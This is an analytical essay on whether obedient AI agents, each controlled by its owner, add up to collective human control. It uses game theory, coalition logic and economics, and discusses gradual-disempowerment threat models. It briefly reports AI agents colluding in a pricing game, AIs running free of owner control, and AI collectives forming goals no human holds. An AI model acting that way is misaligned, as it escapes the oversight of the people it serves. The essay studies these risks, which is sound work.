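# When individual control of AI agents adds up to collective human control

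## The argument that obedient AI keeps humanity in control

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as booking travel, writing and running software, or buying and selling. As people and organisations hand more of their affairs to such agents, they can lose control in at least two ways. A single agent might not do what its owner wants, or every agent might do what its owner wants while people collectively lose control over how things turn out. Most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as humans intend, deals with single systems. Success there would not guarantee collective human control, even though people would seem to be the only ones in charge if every machine obeyed somebody. A few terms from economics and game theory help explain why.

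### Some terms

When one party acts for another, economists call the first the *agent* and the second the *principal*. Someone selling a house is the principal, and her estate agent is the agent. With AI, the machine is the agent, and its principal can just as easily be a company or a ministry as a person.

An agent has *intent alignment* when it tries to do what its principal wants it to do. It can still fail through ignorance or bad luck, and it can serve a bad principal faithfully. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann (2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might follow: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily conflict. For example, an agent that buys a gambler more chips serves his intention but damages his interests.

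An *externality* is an effect of an action on someone who had no say in it, such as factory smoke that settles on a neighbour's washing. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If two commuters each hold the parking space nearer to the other's office, a swap is a Pareto improvement.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. If everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, so everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium. Everyone driving on the right is another. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good. People can be stuck in one even when a Pareto improvement is available, if reaching it would require two or more of them to change their choices at once.

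### The argument in steps

1. Every powerful AI obeys some human.
2. What obedient AIs do is what humans want done.
3. So humans control outcomes.

Hardly anyone defends the argument in this bare form, but some people say similar things. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen the idea that humans will control every AI because they will own it. Cowen was responding to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI setting out to take it. Großmann finds a related argument in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved. He takes the statement to mean that alignment can be solved once and development can then safely resume. He infers a lot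 from one sentence, which doesn't claim that obedient individual systems would be enough. Still, anyone who says development can go ahead once alignment is solved, and who means by alignment that each system obeys, is relying on the three steps above.

Mowshowitz doubts that every powerful AI will obey some human. He expects many people to set their AIs loose on purpose, because an AI that doesn't have to wait for its owner gets more done. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit questions who that human would be. The smarter an AI is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or a government made it, so its principal may be a large institution or the process that runs it. Kulveit argues that before ordinary individuals could be the principals of superhuman AIs, they would have to gain much of the power that bureaucracies, states and corporations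 hold now. Both doubts may well be right, but humanity would not necessarily stay in control even if every AI did obey a human.

The problem lies in the phrase "what humans want done". If we consider each agent separately, the second step is true more or less by definition, since Anna's agent does what Anna wants and Ben's agent does what Ben wants. But the conclusion requires that what all the agents bring about *in combination* is what humans want. Philosophers call inferring this from the claim about each agent the fallacy of composition, the mistake of supposing that a whole must have a property because each of its parts has it.

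Sometimes the inference from parts to whole comes out fine. If every brick is red, the wall is red, because the face of the wall is just the faces of the bricks. If every brick is light, the wall may still be heavy, because weights add up and a wall has many bricks. And a builder can make an arch out of bricks none of which is curved, because shape depends on how the parts fit together. What makes the inference about redness safe is a fact about colour that nobody bothers to state. The argument about AI needs a fact of the same sort about control, and it belongs between the second step and the conclusion:

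> If each human controls what his or her own AI does, then humans together control what all the AIs bring about.

The argument is invalid without that premise, however well the engineers have done their work. Adding the premise makes the conclusion follow, at least for the outcomes that AIs decide.

### Two obedient agents and a bad result

Anna and Ben farm neighbouring land and pump water from the same aquifer. Each has an AI agent running the pumps, with orders to maximise the farm's profit this season. Each agent can pump lightly or heavily, and neither knows what the other will do. The table shows each farm's profit in tens of thousands of euros, with Anna's first.

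| | Ben's agent pumps lightly | Ben's agent pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's agent pumps lightly** | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| **Anna's agent pumps heavily** | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

If Ben's agent pumps lightly, Anna earns 3 from light pumping and 5 from heavy pumping. If Ben's agent pumps heavily, she earns 0 from light pumping and 1 from heavy pumping. Heavy pumping is better for Anna either way, so her agent pumps heavily. Ben's agent faces the same payoffs and does the same, so each farm earns 1.

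This is a prisoner's dilemma. The 1/1 result is its only Nash equilibrium, because a farmer whose agent eased off alone would drop from 1 to 0, whereas in each of the other three cells at least one farmer would gain if their agent switched. Moving from 1/1 to 3/3 would be a Pareto improvement that tripled both incomes, but the externality keeps the agents from getting there. If Anna's agent pumps heavily rather than lightly, she gains 2 and Ben loses 3 when his agent pumps lightly, and she gains 1 and he loses 4 when it pumps heavily. Her agent ignores Ben's loss because she told it to look after her farm.

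No agent in this example disobeyed, misread its orders or pursued goals of its own, and each would have pumped lightly if its principal had told it to. Every agent did what its principal wanted, yet both principals would prefer a different outcome. This one case shows that the missing premise is not always true, but it is no evidence of how often real delegation turns out this way.

An agent can be aligned even if its principal is unhappy with the result. As Großmann points out, if a bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, then "misaligned" just means that something went wrong, and nobody can test for it independently. He wants the target fixed beforehand, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. By that standard, the pump agents were aligned even though their principals are unhappy. A broader definition could count an agent as aligned only if its principal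 likes the final result. But then "every AI obeys some human" becomes a claim about the whole aquifer, and nobody could make it true by working on one agent at a time.

A better objection is that Anna and Ben could both order light pumping, and two neighbours might well agree to do so. Their agreement would then be what limits the pumping, and the obedient agents would only carry it out. Each neighbour would also still have a reason to break the agreement, since one who breaks it while the other keeps it gets 5 instead of 3.

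### Who holds what

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a broader argument than the prisoner's dilemma and describes a different mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues apply "alignment" to societies as well as machines, meaning the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. They argue that the economy, the state and culture are fairly well aligned today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A customer can reliably buy coffee mainly because she can earn money by doing useful work.

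If AI does that work better and more cheaply, both supports weaken. Most income no longer goes to workers, strikes lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing people can then spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion, so trouble in one system spreads to the others. People might stay rich in absolute terms but have less say in decisions, or, in the worse case, be unable to afford land, energy and food. All of this could happen without any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient".

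This argument uses economics and history to reason about a situation nobody has observed. Its proponents acknowledge this, remarking that societies' dependence on people is hard to appreciate because we have never seen a society without it. The argument also relies on a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

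The scenario is also not a clean test of the three-step argument, because some of its force comes from breaking the premise that AIs obey. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the thesis and thinks it understated, points out that the AIs in the scenario need not be misaligned, disobey, revolt or collude. But he adds his own assumption that AIs will increasingly run free of direct control by any owner. Suppose someone releases an AI to pursue a goal, and it keeps pursuing that goal after its owner would prefer something else. The AI was obedient when it was released, but it is doubtful that it still counts as obeying.

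According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. In the second case, "humans control outcomes" is still literally true, so it matters which humans the claim refers to. Cowen, as Mowshowitz quotes him, asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Mowshowitz replies that no single body was ever in charge, but that people's preferences and decisions, unequally weighted, have been the main influence on events.

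John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives the most direct defence of obedience as a solution in a comment on Mowshowitz's review. A *corrigible* AI ordinarily means one that lets its principal correct it or switch it off. Wentworth uses the term in a stronger sense, for an AI that acts as a component of a larger agent, so that using it is like gaining prosthetic legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair. He writes that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that such an AI would solve, though he admits that the idea is still at the conceptual stage.

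This reply is a strong answer to the fear that machines will push people aside, because a person whose AI is an extension of her has not been pushed aside. It is much less helpful in the case of Anna and Ben. If each agent were a perfect extension of its farmer, the numbers in the table would stay the same, and Anna would still pump heavily. But Wentworth's notion includes more than extension. The comment mentions a sense of "corrigibility" that he shares with "David", meaning David Lorell, his co-author on *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*. Their example there is a restaurant, where someone can avoid interfering with the subgoals that most people present are pursuing, whatever those people ultimately want. They then extend the same consideration to the whole world. An agent built that way might well leave Ben his water, but it would do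 so because it gives weight to people other than its principal, which goes beyond obedience.

Großmann argues the opposite, writing that "Alignment does not compose." In his view, a model's alignment can justify deploying it only if that alignment holds when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If people need a separate notion of alignment for the group, the guarantee has not carried over. The same problem recurs when the group interacts with human institutions and changing incentives, so somebody has to establish alignment again at every level.

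He supports this with experiments by others. De Marzo and colleagues, for instance, count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default opinion, and they find that pressure to conform can drive a whole population to the opposite one. Shen and colleagues built multi-agent organisations out of models trained to follow an ethical constitution. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on the ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment differently and that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies therefore don't refute a claim about obedient agents, since the agents in them may have been slightly flawed from the start. His slogan is also stronger than his argument supports. Elsewhere in the paper he writes that alignment does not *generally* compose, a weaker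 claim that the pumps already support and under which alignment may still compose in some situations.

### What would make control compose

The missing premise would be true under the right conditions. Some of these conditions can substitute for others. For example, neighbours who can make and keep an agreement do not need separate aquifers. The candidate conditions are listed below.

1. Outcomes are separable, meaning that each one divides into parts that a single principal's agent settles alone and that matter to that principal alone.
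2. Where outcomes are not separable, the choice that is best for each principal does not lead to a result that all of them would reject.
3. Competition leaves principals free to give the instructions they would otherwise give, a matter on which the alignment researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano have disagreed.
4. People who each oversee one part of a system can see enough between them to steer the whole.
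5. The group has a joint intention, an aim that its members hold together and coordinate to achieve, so that there is something for outcomes to follow.
6. When one principal has many agents, the agents' combined work is still what that principal intends.
7. When many principals share one AI model, it serves each of them as faithfully as a separate agent would.
8. Everyone whom the agents' actions affect has an agent too.
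9. People can notice a collective process going wrong, and stop it, while stopping it is still possible.
10. Where other conditions fail, agents can negotiate for their principals and win back the control that was lost, which Ryan Greenblatt thinks likelier than David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, does.

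## What it means for one person, and for many people, to control an outcome

The missing premise uses the word "control" twice, first for each person's control of her own agent and then for people's collective control of what all the agents bring about. The second use can mean at least four things, and the premise is nearly true under one of these meanings and false under another.

A principal has individual control when her agent does what she intends and would have done something else if she had intended something else. The second condition matters because the first can be met by accident. If Anna wants her pump to run heavily and its valve has rusted open, the pump does what she wants, but it would run heavily whatever she wanted. To find the fault, someone would have to change the order and see whether the pumping changed.

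*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a similar condition to define an agent. The paper counts something as an agent if its behaviour fits the rational pursuit of some goal, and as a non-trivial agent only if it also behaves differently in at least two situations. The second condition rules out things like rocks, which meet the first because any behaviour is rational for something that values all outcomes equally.

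A person may also control an outcome only within a range. If Anna's agent will pump lightly or heavily on request but will never switch the pump off, she controls how much it pumps but not whether it pumps.

### Four claims about the group

Someone who says that humans control an outcome might mean any of the following:

1. Some human authorised every action that led to it.
2. The outcome varies with what people intend.
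3. People acting together could secure any of a range of outcomes.
4. People do secure the outcome they jointly intend.

Short names for these are authorisation, dependence, power and exercise. Collective control requires both power and exercise.

Authorisation is the weakest form of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives an example from the Treaty of Rome, which set the voting rules for the six founding members of the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never total eleven. Its minister had complete control over that vote but no influence on the result, and the same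 would have been true if a perfectly obedient AI agent had cast it.

### What a group can force

"Could secure" is vague until we say what the people outside the group are doing. Game theorists make it exact with an *effectivity function*, which Moulin and Peleg introduced in 1982 to study voting in committees. For each group C, the function E lists the sets of outcomes that the group can force. A set X is in E(C) if the members of C have a joint choice that makes the outcome fall inside X, whatever everyone else does. In symbols:

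> X ∈ E(C) if and only if there is a joint choice s by C such that, for every choice t by the others, the outcome of s and t lies in X.

In the case of the two farms, let LH stand for the outcome in which Anna's agent pumps lightly and Ben's heavily, and likewise for the other three. The smallest sets that each group can force are these:

| Group | Smallest sets it can force |
|---|---|
| Anna | {LL, LH} and {HL, HH} |
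| Ben | {LL, HL} and {LH, HH} |
| Anna and Ben | {LL}, {LH}, {HL} and {HH} |

Anna can't force LL, because Ben might order heavy pumping. But if she keeps the outcome within {LL, LH} and Ben keeps it within {LL, HL}, the only outcome left is LL. This is an example of *superadditivity*, the general rule that two groups with no members in common can together force the overlap of what each can force separately.

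The logician Marc Pauly turned this into a formal language, coalition logic, which Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, extends to processes with many steps. The formula [C]φ means that group C can force an outcome in which the statement φ is true. If φ is "both farms earn 3", then [Anna, Ben]φ is true, while [Anna]φ and [Ben]φ are false. Superadditivity becomes an axiom:

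> [C]φ ∧ [D]ψ → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), where C and D have no members in common.

According to a result in the 2001 paper, individuals acting alone can force everything that the group can force only in a dictatorship, where one person's choice settles the outcome. Without a dictator, a list of what each person can force always leaves out something that people can force together.

So the group can force whatever its members can force individually, and more. If every agent carries out whatever its principal orders, all the principals together can force any outcome that some combination of the agents' actions would produce. This argument needs some assumptions, and *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three that coalition logic normally makes: every group always has something it can do, separate groups can always carry out their choices at the same time, and everyone's choices together determine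 a single outcome. The second assumption fails if Anna and Ben each order the last of the water, and the third fails if the harvest also depends on the weather.

If these assumptions hold, obedient agents collectively give their principals power over everything the agents determine. This result is modest, because using that power might require every principal on Earth to cooperate.

### A power that nobody uses

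In the prisoner's dilemma between Anna and Ben, authorisation holds because each of them gave the order, dependence holds because different orders would have produced a different outcome, and power holds because together they can force LL. But exercise fails because the outcome doesn't follow a joint intention. If the farmers never considered the matter together, they had no such intention. If they agreed on light pumping but left their agents on "maximise profit", the outcome departed from what they intended.

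Effectivity functions can't explain this failure because they leave out people's preferences. Adding preferences gives the *core*, the set of outcomes from which no group is both able and willing to move. HH is not in the core because Anna and Ben can force LL and both prefer it. HL is not in the core because Ben gets 0 there and can guarantee himself at least 1 by pumping heavily. LH is excluded for the same reason, with Anna in Ben's place. LL is the only outcome in the core, even though HH is the only Nash equilibrium, because the core allows for groups acting together.

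Anna and Ben may not really hold a power together if they have no way to coordinate. In *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, the philosopher Hawke points out that coalition logic assumes a group's members can coordinate. He describes two generals who can defeat an enemy only by attacking at the same moment. Many moments would work, but the generals can't communicate. In coalition logic, they have the power to win. Hawke thinks they can't enforce victory, and he sees little difference between lacking an ability and being unable to use it.

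The farmers have a different problem. Hawke also defines what two people can achieve without communicating, if they share a goal and neither takes an action that would certainly defeat it. By that definition, Anna and Ben could reach LL. Heavy pumping by either of them rules LL out, so if both had adopted it as their goal, each would order light pumping. The generals share a goal but still have to guess the hour, whereas the farmers know what to do but each has a reason not to do it. Hawke notes that in a prisoner's dilemma the players would need binding commitments as well as talking. It seems fair to say that Anna and Ben have a power they don't use, though that doesn't mean using it would be easy.

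It is harder to check whether a group exercises control than whether it has the power to, because someone has to establish what the group is aiming at. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a behavioural test. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as a single goal-directed agent predicts what it does. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then shifted the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted its median voter's choice, the predictions had 89% less error than a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9% worse than the baseline. With random selection, a human still authorises every decision and the result still depends on someone's intentions, but the country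 doesn't behave like one agent with a stable aim.

Passing the test is not enough for human control. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several AI systems might form a collective agent with goals that none of its members has. The outcome would then follow that agent's aim rather than one that people jointly hold.

### A bank run

A bank takes deposits that people can withdraw at any time and invests them in projects that pay off later. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* that this arrangement has two equilibria, one of which is a run. Suppose 100 people deposit €1 each. A euro invested for two years grows to €1.50, but the bank gets back only €1 if it ends the investment after one year. The bank promises €1.10 to anyone who withdraws after a year, and those who wait share whatever is left. Twenty-five people need their money early. If only they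 withdraw, the bank pays out €27.50, the remaining €72.50 grows to €108.75, and the other 75 people get €1.45 each. If everyone tries to withdraw after a year, the bank runs out of money after paying about 90 people, and the rest get nothing. Anyone who expects a run is therefore better off joining it, although everyone does worse on average than if there had been no run.

Each depositor authorises her own withdrawal. The outcome depends on what the depositors collectively intend, but during a run no single depositor could save the bank by changing her mind. A fairly small group could guarantee its members more than they would get by withdrawing. If 28 of the patient depositors stay, they get about €1.11 each even if all 72 others withdraw. None of the 28 could secure this result alone. Unlike Anna and Ben, each has no reason to withdraw as long as she is confident that the other 27 will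 stay, because withdrawing would get her only €1.10.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) reports a similar experiment with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Fifteen copies of a model played depositors over twelve rounds, in a bank that would survive if enough of them kept their money in. When depositors couldn't communicate or make commitments, the bank failed in 77% of trials, and in every trial with four of the seven models. In another version, depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, and the bank failed in 26% of trials. The depositors had the power to keep the bank open in both versions, but they used it more often in the second. Coalition members could also see one another's positions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of commitment from that of information. The depositors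 also weren't acting for human principals, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often obedient agents would leave such a power unused.

### An outcome with two sufficient causes

Suppose a spring between the farms dries up if either farm pumps heavily. Both do, and the spring dries up. If only Anna had ordered light pumping, it would still have dried up, and the same is true of Ben. If we test for dependence one person at a time, we get the absurd answer that neither farmer's choice mattered. We therefore need to test groups as well. If both had ordered light pumping, the spring would have survived. The effectivity table also shows that either farmer alone can force the spring to dry up, but that saving it takes both.

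*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives a related example in which three factories make decisions that can kill the fish in nearby lakes. If one company owns two of the factories, it can do things that neither factory could do alone, including guarantee that the fish in one lake die. Yet some sequences of decisions lead to a harm that neither this company nor the owner of the third factory could have prevented. If ownership is divided differently, one company has a way to save the fish in every such sequence. Merging control can therefore ensure that someone is able to prevent a harm, but it can also create a new power to cause one.

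### A ruler who gives people what they want

An absolute ruler might find out what his subjects want and do it. If they had wanted something else, he would have done that instead, so the outcome depends on what they want. But they have no power to force any particular outcome, because that would mean securing it whatever everyone else does, and the ruler could change his mind. Their effectivity function therefore contains only the set of all outcomes.

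Philosophers in the republican tradition have long objected to this kind of arrangement as domination. In the words of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on their view, "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) compares domination with the philosopher Kolodny's account of subordination, on which people should avoid "rule by a will other than one's own". Both objections apply even when the ruler is kind.

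Whether the subjects control the outcome does depend on which options the ruler has. If he could not refuse, his subjects' wishes would force the outcome, and he would be more like a servant. A perfectly obedient AI agent is assumed to be unable to refuse. One could argue that a human ruler of sufficiently good character could not refuse either, but rulers die and change their minds, so a ruler's character is a poor basis for a lasting arrangement.

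Voters can hold power without agreeing on anything. When three people decide by majority, each of the three possible pairs can force either result. All the pairs hold this power at once, but no two can use it in opposite directions, because any two share a member. *Rule by Multiple Majorities* bases a theory of popular control on the same idea, that overlapping majorities can all have control at once even if there is no single popular will. This would give the majorities power, but exercising it, as defined here, still requires a joint intention.

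### A winning plan that nobody can identify

In *Together We Know How to Achieve*, Naumov and Tao (2017) describe a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She has a winning strategy and knows that she has one, but she doesn't know which road to take.

In the group version, three people vote left or right. The majority decides, so any two of them can force either result. Left is correct in one situation and right in another, and the first two voters can't tell which situation they are in, even if they pool what they know. They can win, and know that they can, but they don't know how. The second and third voters have the same voting power and are also unsure which of two situations they face, but right is correct in both, so they know how to win and can do it reliably.

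A group doesn't need every member to understand the whole plan. *Representing Strategies* (2016) notes that each member can know his or her own part while none can identify the complete plan. Combining what people know how to do is harder when plans take many steps. In Naumov and Tao's logic, where plans have one step, separate groups can always combine their know-how. In *Distributed Knowing How* (2025), they can't always do so, because two plans may take different numbers of steps or be impossible to carry out together.

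A group can also have power over each step without having power over the result. Pauly describes a six-member body in which a three-member subcommittee chooses which of two versions of a law to propose. The full body votes, and a rejected proposal goes back to the subcommittee. The subcommittee can make sure that only the version it wants can pass, but it can't make sure that any version does, because the other members can keep rejecting proposals forever.

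### Good results without control

Suppose electricity becomes more expensive, so that heavy pumping costs each farm an extra 3. If Ben's agent pumps lightly, Anna now earns 3 by pumping lightly and 2 by pumping heavily. If Ben's agent pumps heavily, she earns 0 by pumping lightly and −2 by pumping heavily. Both agents therefore pump lightly, and both farms earn 3. The farmers are as well off as if they had agreed to pump lightly and kept the agreement, but they haven't exercised any joint control. Their agents pump lightly because of the price of electricity, and if it falls again, the agents will return to heavy pumping and both farms will earn less.

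The reverse can happen too. Anna and Ben could agree to drain the aquifer this season, order their agents to do it, get exactly what they jointly intended, and regret it for years.

Welfare is about how well off people are in the outcome that occurs, while control also depends on what would have happened if people had jointly intended something else. Someone who cares only about welfare could reasonably be content with the kindly ruler or the helpful electricity price for as long as it lasts. But how good or bad the outcome is doesn't by itself show whether people were in control.

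## Separable outcomes and what happens when actions become coupled

Individual control adds up to collective control in at least one simple case, when no agent affects anything that matters to anyone except its own principal. Suppose Anna and Ben each had a private aquifer and neither cared how the other's farm did. Each farmer's harvest would then depend only on that farmer's own agent, and if both agents obeyed, both farmers would get what they asked for.

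### A case where obedience is enough

An outcome is *separable* if it divides into parts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, one for each principal, and two things are true of every part:

- Agent i's action aᵢ settles part i by itself, so that xᵢ = fᵢ(aᵢ).
- Principal i cares about part i and about no other part.

An agent *obeys*, for present purposes, if it produces what its principal intends whenever it is able to. This is more than intent alignment requires. We can now state the result:

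> If the outcome is separable, every agent obeys, and each principal intends something their agent can produce, then every principal gets what they intended.

The proof starts with an arbitrary principal i, who intends part i to be some particular xᵢ*. Agent i can produce xᵢ* and obeys, so it takes an action aᵢ for which fᵢ(aᵢ) = xᵢ*. Because fᵢ depends only on agent i's action, part i is xᵢ* whatever the other agents do. Principal i had no intentions about the other parts, so the outcome satisfies everything principal i intended. Since i was arbitrary, the same is true for every principal.

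Each principal also has control, because their agent would have produced a different result within its range if they had intended it. By superadditivity, the group can force any combination of parts that its members can force separately. The group may never have formed a joint intention, but it would have had little use for one, because nobody would have a reason to object to anyone else's part if the members met to agree on an outcome.

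This result is close to trivial, but it shows what has to go wrong before obedience stops being enough. Either half of the definition can fail while the other holds. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) describes two rovers that carry out experiments independently, so neither can influence what happens to the other. Each earns a reward for its own experiments, but the total reward also depends on some experiments that both complete. Each rover settles its own part of the outcome, but the value of that part depends on what the other rover does. Similarly, Anna's agent alone might choose the colour of her barn, but the colour also affects Ben, who has to look at it.

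Some real work is nearly separable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how the company looks for security flaws in software by assigning each AI agent a different codebase or a different part of one. If one agent misses a flaw, that doesn't affect the others' work.

### When people affect one another only through prices

People who trade with each other don't have separable outcomes. If Anna's agent buys a lot of fertiliser, the price rises and Ben pays more. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics allows for effects like this one. It concerns a *competitive equilibrium*, in which everyone buys the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford, and supply equals demand. The theorem's assumptions, which Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sets out before asking how AI might upset them, are roughly these:

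- Markets are complete, so everything that people care about has a price.
- Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is big enough to move them.
- People have well-defined preferences, and whatever bundle someone has, there is another one very close to it that they would like better.
- No action affects other people except through prices.

If all of this is true, no Pareto improvement on the equilibrium is possible. The proof is short when people trade a fixed stock of goods. Suppose someone could divide the same stock differently, making Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new bundle must cost more than her budget, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their budget, or they could have afforded something slightly better than what they chose. Together, the new bundles would cost more than everyone's combined budgets. But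 those budgets add up to the value of the whole stock, and redistributing the stock doesn't change its value at the same prices, so no such division exists.

The last assumption does not hold for the shared aquifer. If fertiliser becomes more expensive and Ben pays €100 more, the seller receives that €100. But when Anna's agent pumps heavily, Ben loses more than she gains, and nobody compensates him.

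The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, because any transfer would make that person worse off. Coles and Hammond, in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, point out that the standard theory assumes everyone could survive without trading. Once they drop that assumption, there are market equilibria in which some people starve. Such an equilibrium can still be efficient if feeding the hungry would make anyone else worse off. This resembles the worst outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people's labour no longer earns them enough to buy food.

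The theorem doesn't guarantee control either. Anna decides how much wheat her agent sells, but the price depends on what everyone else owns and wants, and the theorem assumes she can't change it. The only bundle she can guarantee herself is the one she started with. If people stop eating wheat, she may be ruined, even though the new equilibrium will be as efficient as the old one. People don't choose prices collectively, so the outcome need not match anything they jointly intend.

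AI agents could bring real markets closer to some of the theorem's conditions and further from others. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI shoppers to make trading much easier by researching products and comparing prices. But even an aligned agent can misjudge what its principal wants. In a large market, these mistakes distort prices little if they are independent and average out to zero, but if many agents lean towards the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want. Agents may also collude instead of taking prices as given, as the ones Anthropic put in a pricing game soon did.

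Perrier identifies another assumption, which economists rarely state: the one who chooses is also the one whose welfare counts. Delegation separates the two. Perrier measures the resulting gap as

> D(d) = U_d − W_π(d),

where U_d is the objective that delegate d pursues and W_π(d) is the welfare of its principal. If delegates hire further delegates, the gap at the end of the chain is the sum of what each link adds. An obedient agent can still leave a gap if its principal, like the gambler who wants more chips, intends something that is bad for him. Perrier recovers the theorem by supposing that markets or institutions take care of this gap, along with manipulation and several other problems. The classical proof then works on a longer list of goods, but this also means that a real economy has many more conditions to meet.

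### Weak links and the passage of time

Many effects on other people have no price but are small. The economist Herbert Simon worked out when it is safe to ignore them. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied *nearly decomposable* systems, which are made up of groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explains the idea with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Simon concludes more generally that each part behaves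 almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. For a room, that aggregate is something like the average temperature elsewhere.

If each room stands for a person and her agent, she has nearly full control of her room's temperature this afternoon and very little next month. How long her control lasts depends on how fast heat leaks between rooms. If a room loses 1% of the remaining difference between its temperature and the building's average each hour, it loses 21% of the initial difference in a day and 82% in a week. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed that the accuracy of treating such groups separately depends in part on the strongest coupling between them.

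Simon thought most social systems were nearly decomposable. One reason he gave was that a human being "can carry on only one conversation at a time", which limits how many people can take part in most kinds of interaction. An office worker deals mainly with a few colleagues, so the boundaries between departments act like the walls between rooms.

### Many small effects

Weak links can still matter a great deal if there are enough of them. Suppose each person has an agent that takes an action between −1 and 1, and person i's result is

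> xᵢ = aᵢ + k × (the sum of everyone else's actions).

Let k be 0.01, so that each other person has a hundredth of the influence you have over your own result. Together, 10 others have a tenth of your influence, and 1,000 have ten times as much as you. The table shows the best result you can guarantee yourself by choosing 1 if all the others choose −1.

| Number of others | Their combined weight | Best result you can guarantee |
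|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −9 |

With fewer than 100 other agents, your agent could always cancel out their effect if it could see what they were doing, although agents that all correct for one another can set off feedback loops. With more than 100, your agent may be too weak to cancel their effect, even though it still does exactly what you tell it and you still completely control your own action.

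The group hardly loses any power. Suppose that n people want the results x₁, …, xₙ, which add up to X. The sum of their actions must then be

> S = X / (1 + k(n − 1)),

and each person's action must be

> aᵢ = (xᵢ − kS) / (1 − k).

For any k between 0 and 1, exactly one set of actions produces any given set of results, and the group can reach those results if all those actions lie between −1 and 1. For example, 1,001 people can all get a result of 1 if each agent chooses 1/11, or 11 if each chooses 1. Two people's results can differ by at most 1.98, compared with 2 without coupling. So with 1,000 others, each person has lost her guarantee, but the group can still do nearly everything it could do before. The group loses something important when k reaches 1, because everyone then gets the same result, as with a shared climate, and people can only choose its level together.

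Coupling isn't always harmful. If everyone in this example wants the highest possible result, the obedient agents all choose 1 and everyone gets 11. But if k is −0.01, the same choices give everyone −9, though they could all have had 0 by doing nothing. Each agent adds 1 to its own principal's result and takes 0.01 from each of 1,000 other people, or 10 in total.

Checking that each link is weak is therefore not enough. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) relaxes the requirement that agents have no influence on one another, but it limits the combined influence of all the other agents on any one agent to δ. In the example, this combined influence grows from 0.1 to 10.

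### Whether capable agents will raise coupling

Simon thought social systems stay nearly decomposable because a person can hold only one conversation at a time. That limit no longer applies if each person's agent can deal with thousands of others at once. Even if every link stays as weak as before, there will be many more of them.

Agents may also share infrastructure, and many may be copies of the same model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that the same flaw can appear in every agent built to one specification. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. Similarity is a separate problem from coupling, since a thousand people whose agents make the same mistake needn't affect each other, but it makes existing coupling worse. In the example above, if 1,000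 others choose 1 or −1 at random, their choices mostly cancel out and typically shift your result by about 0.3. If they all make the same choice, they shift it by 10.

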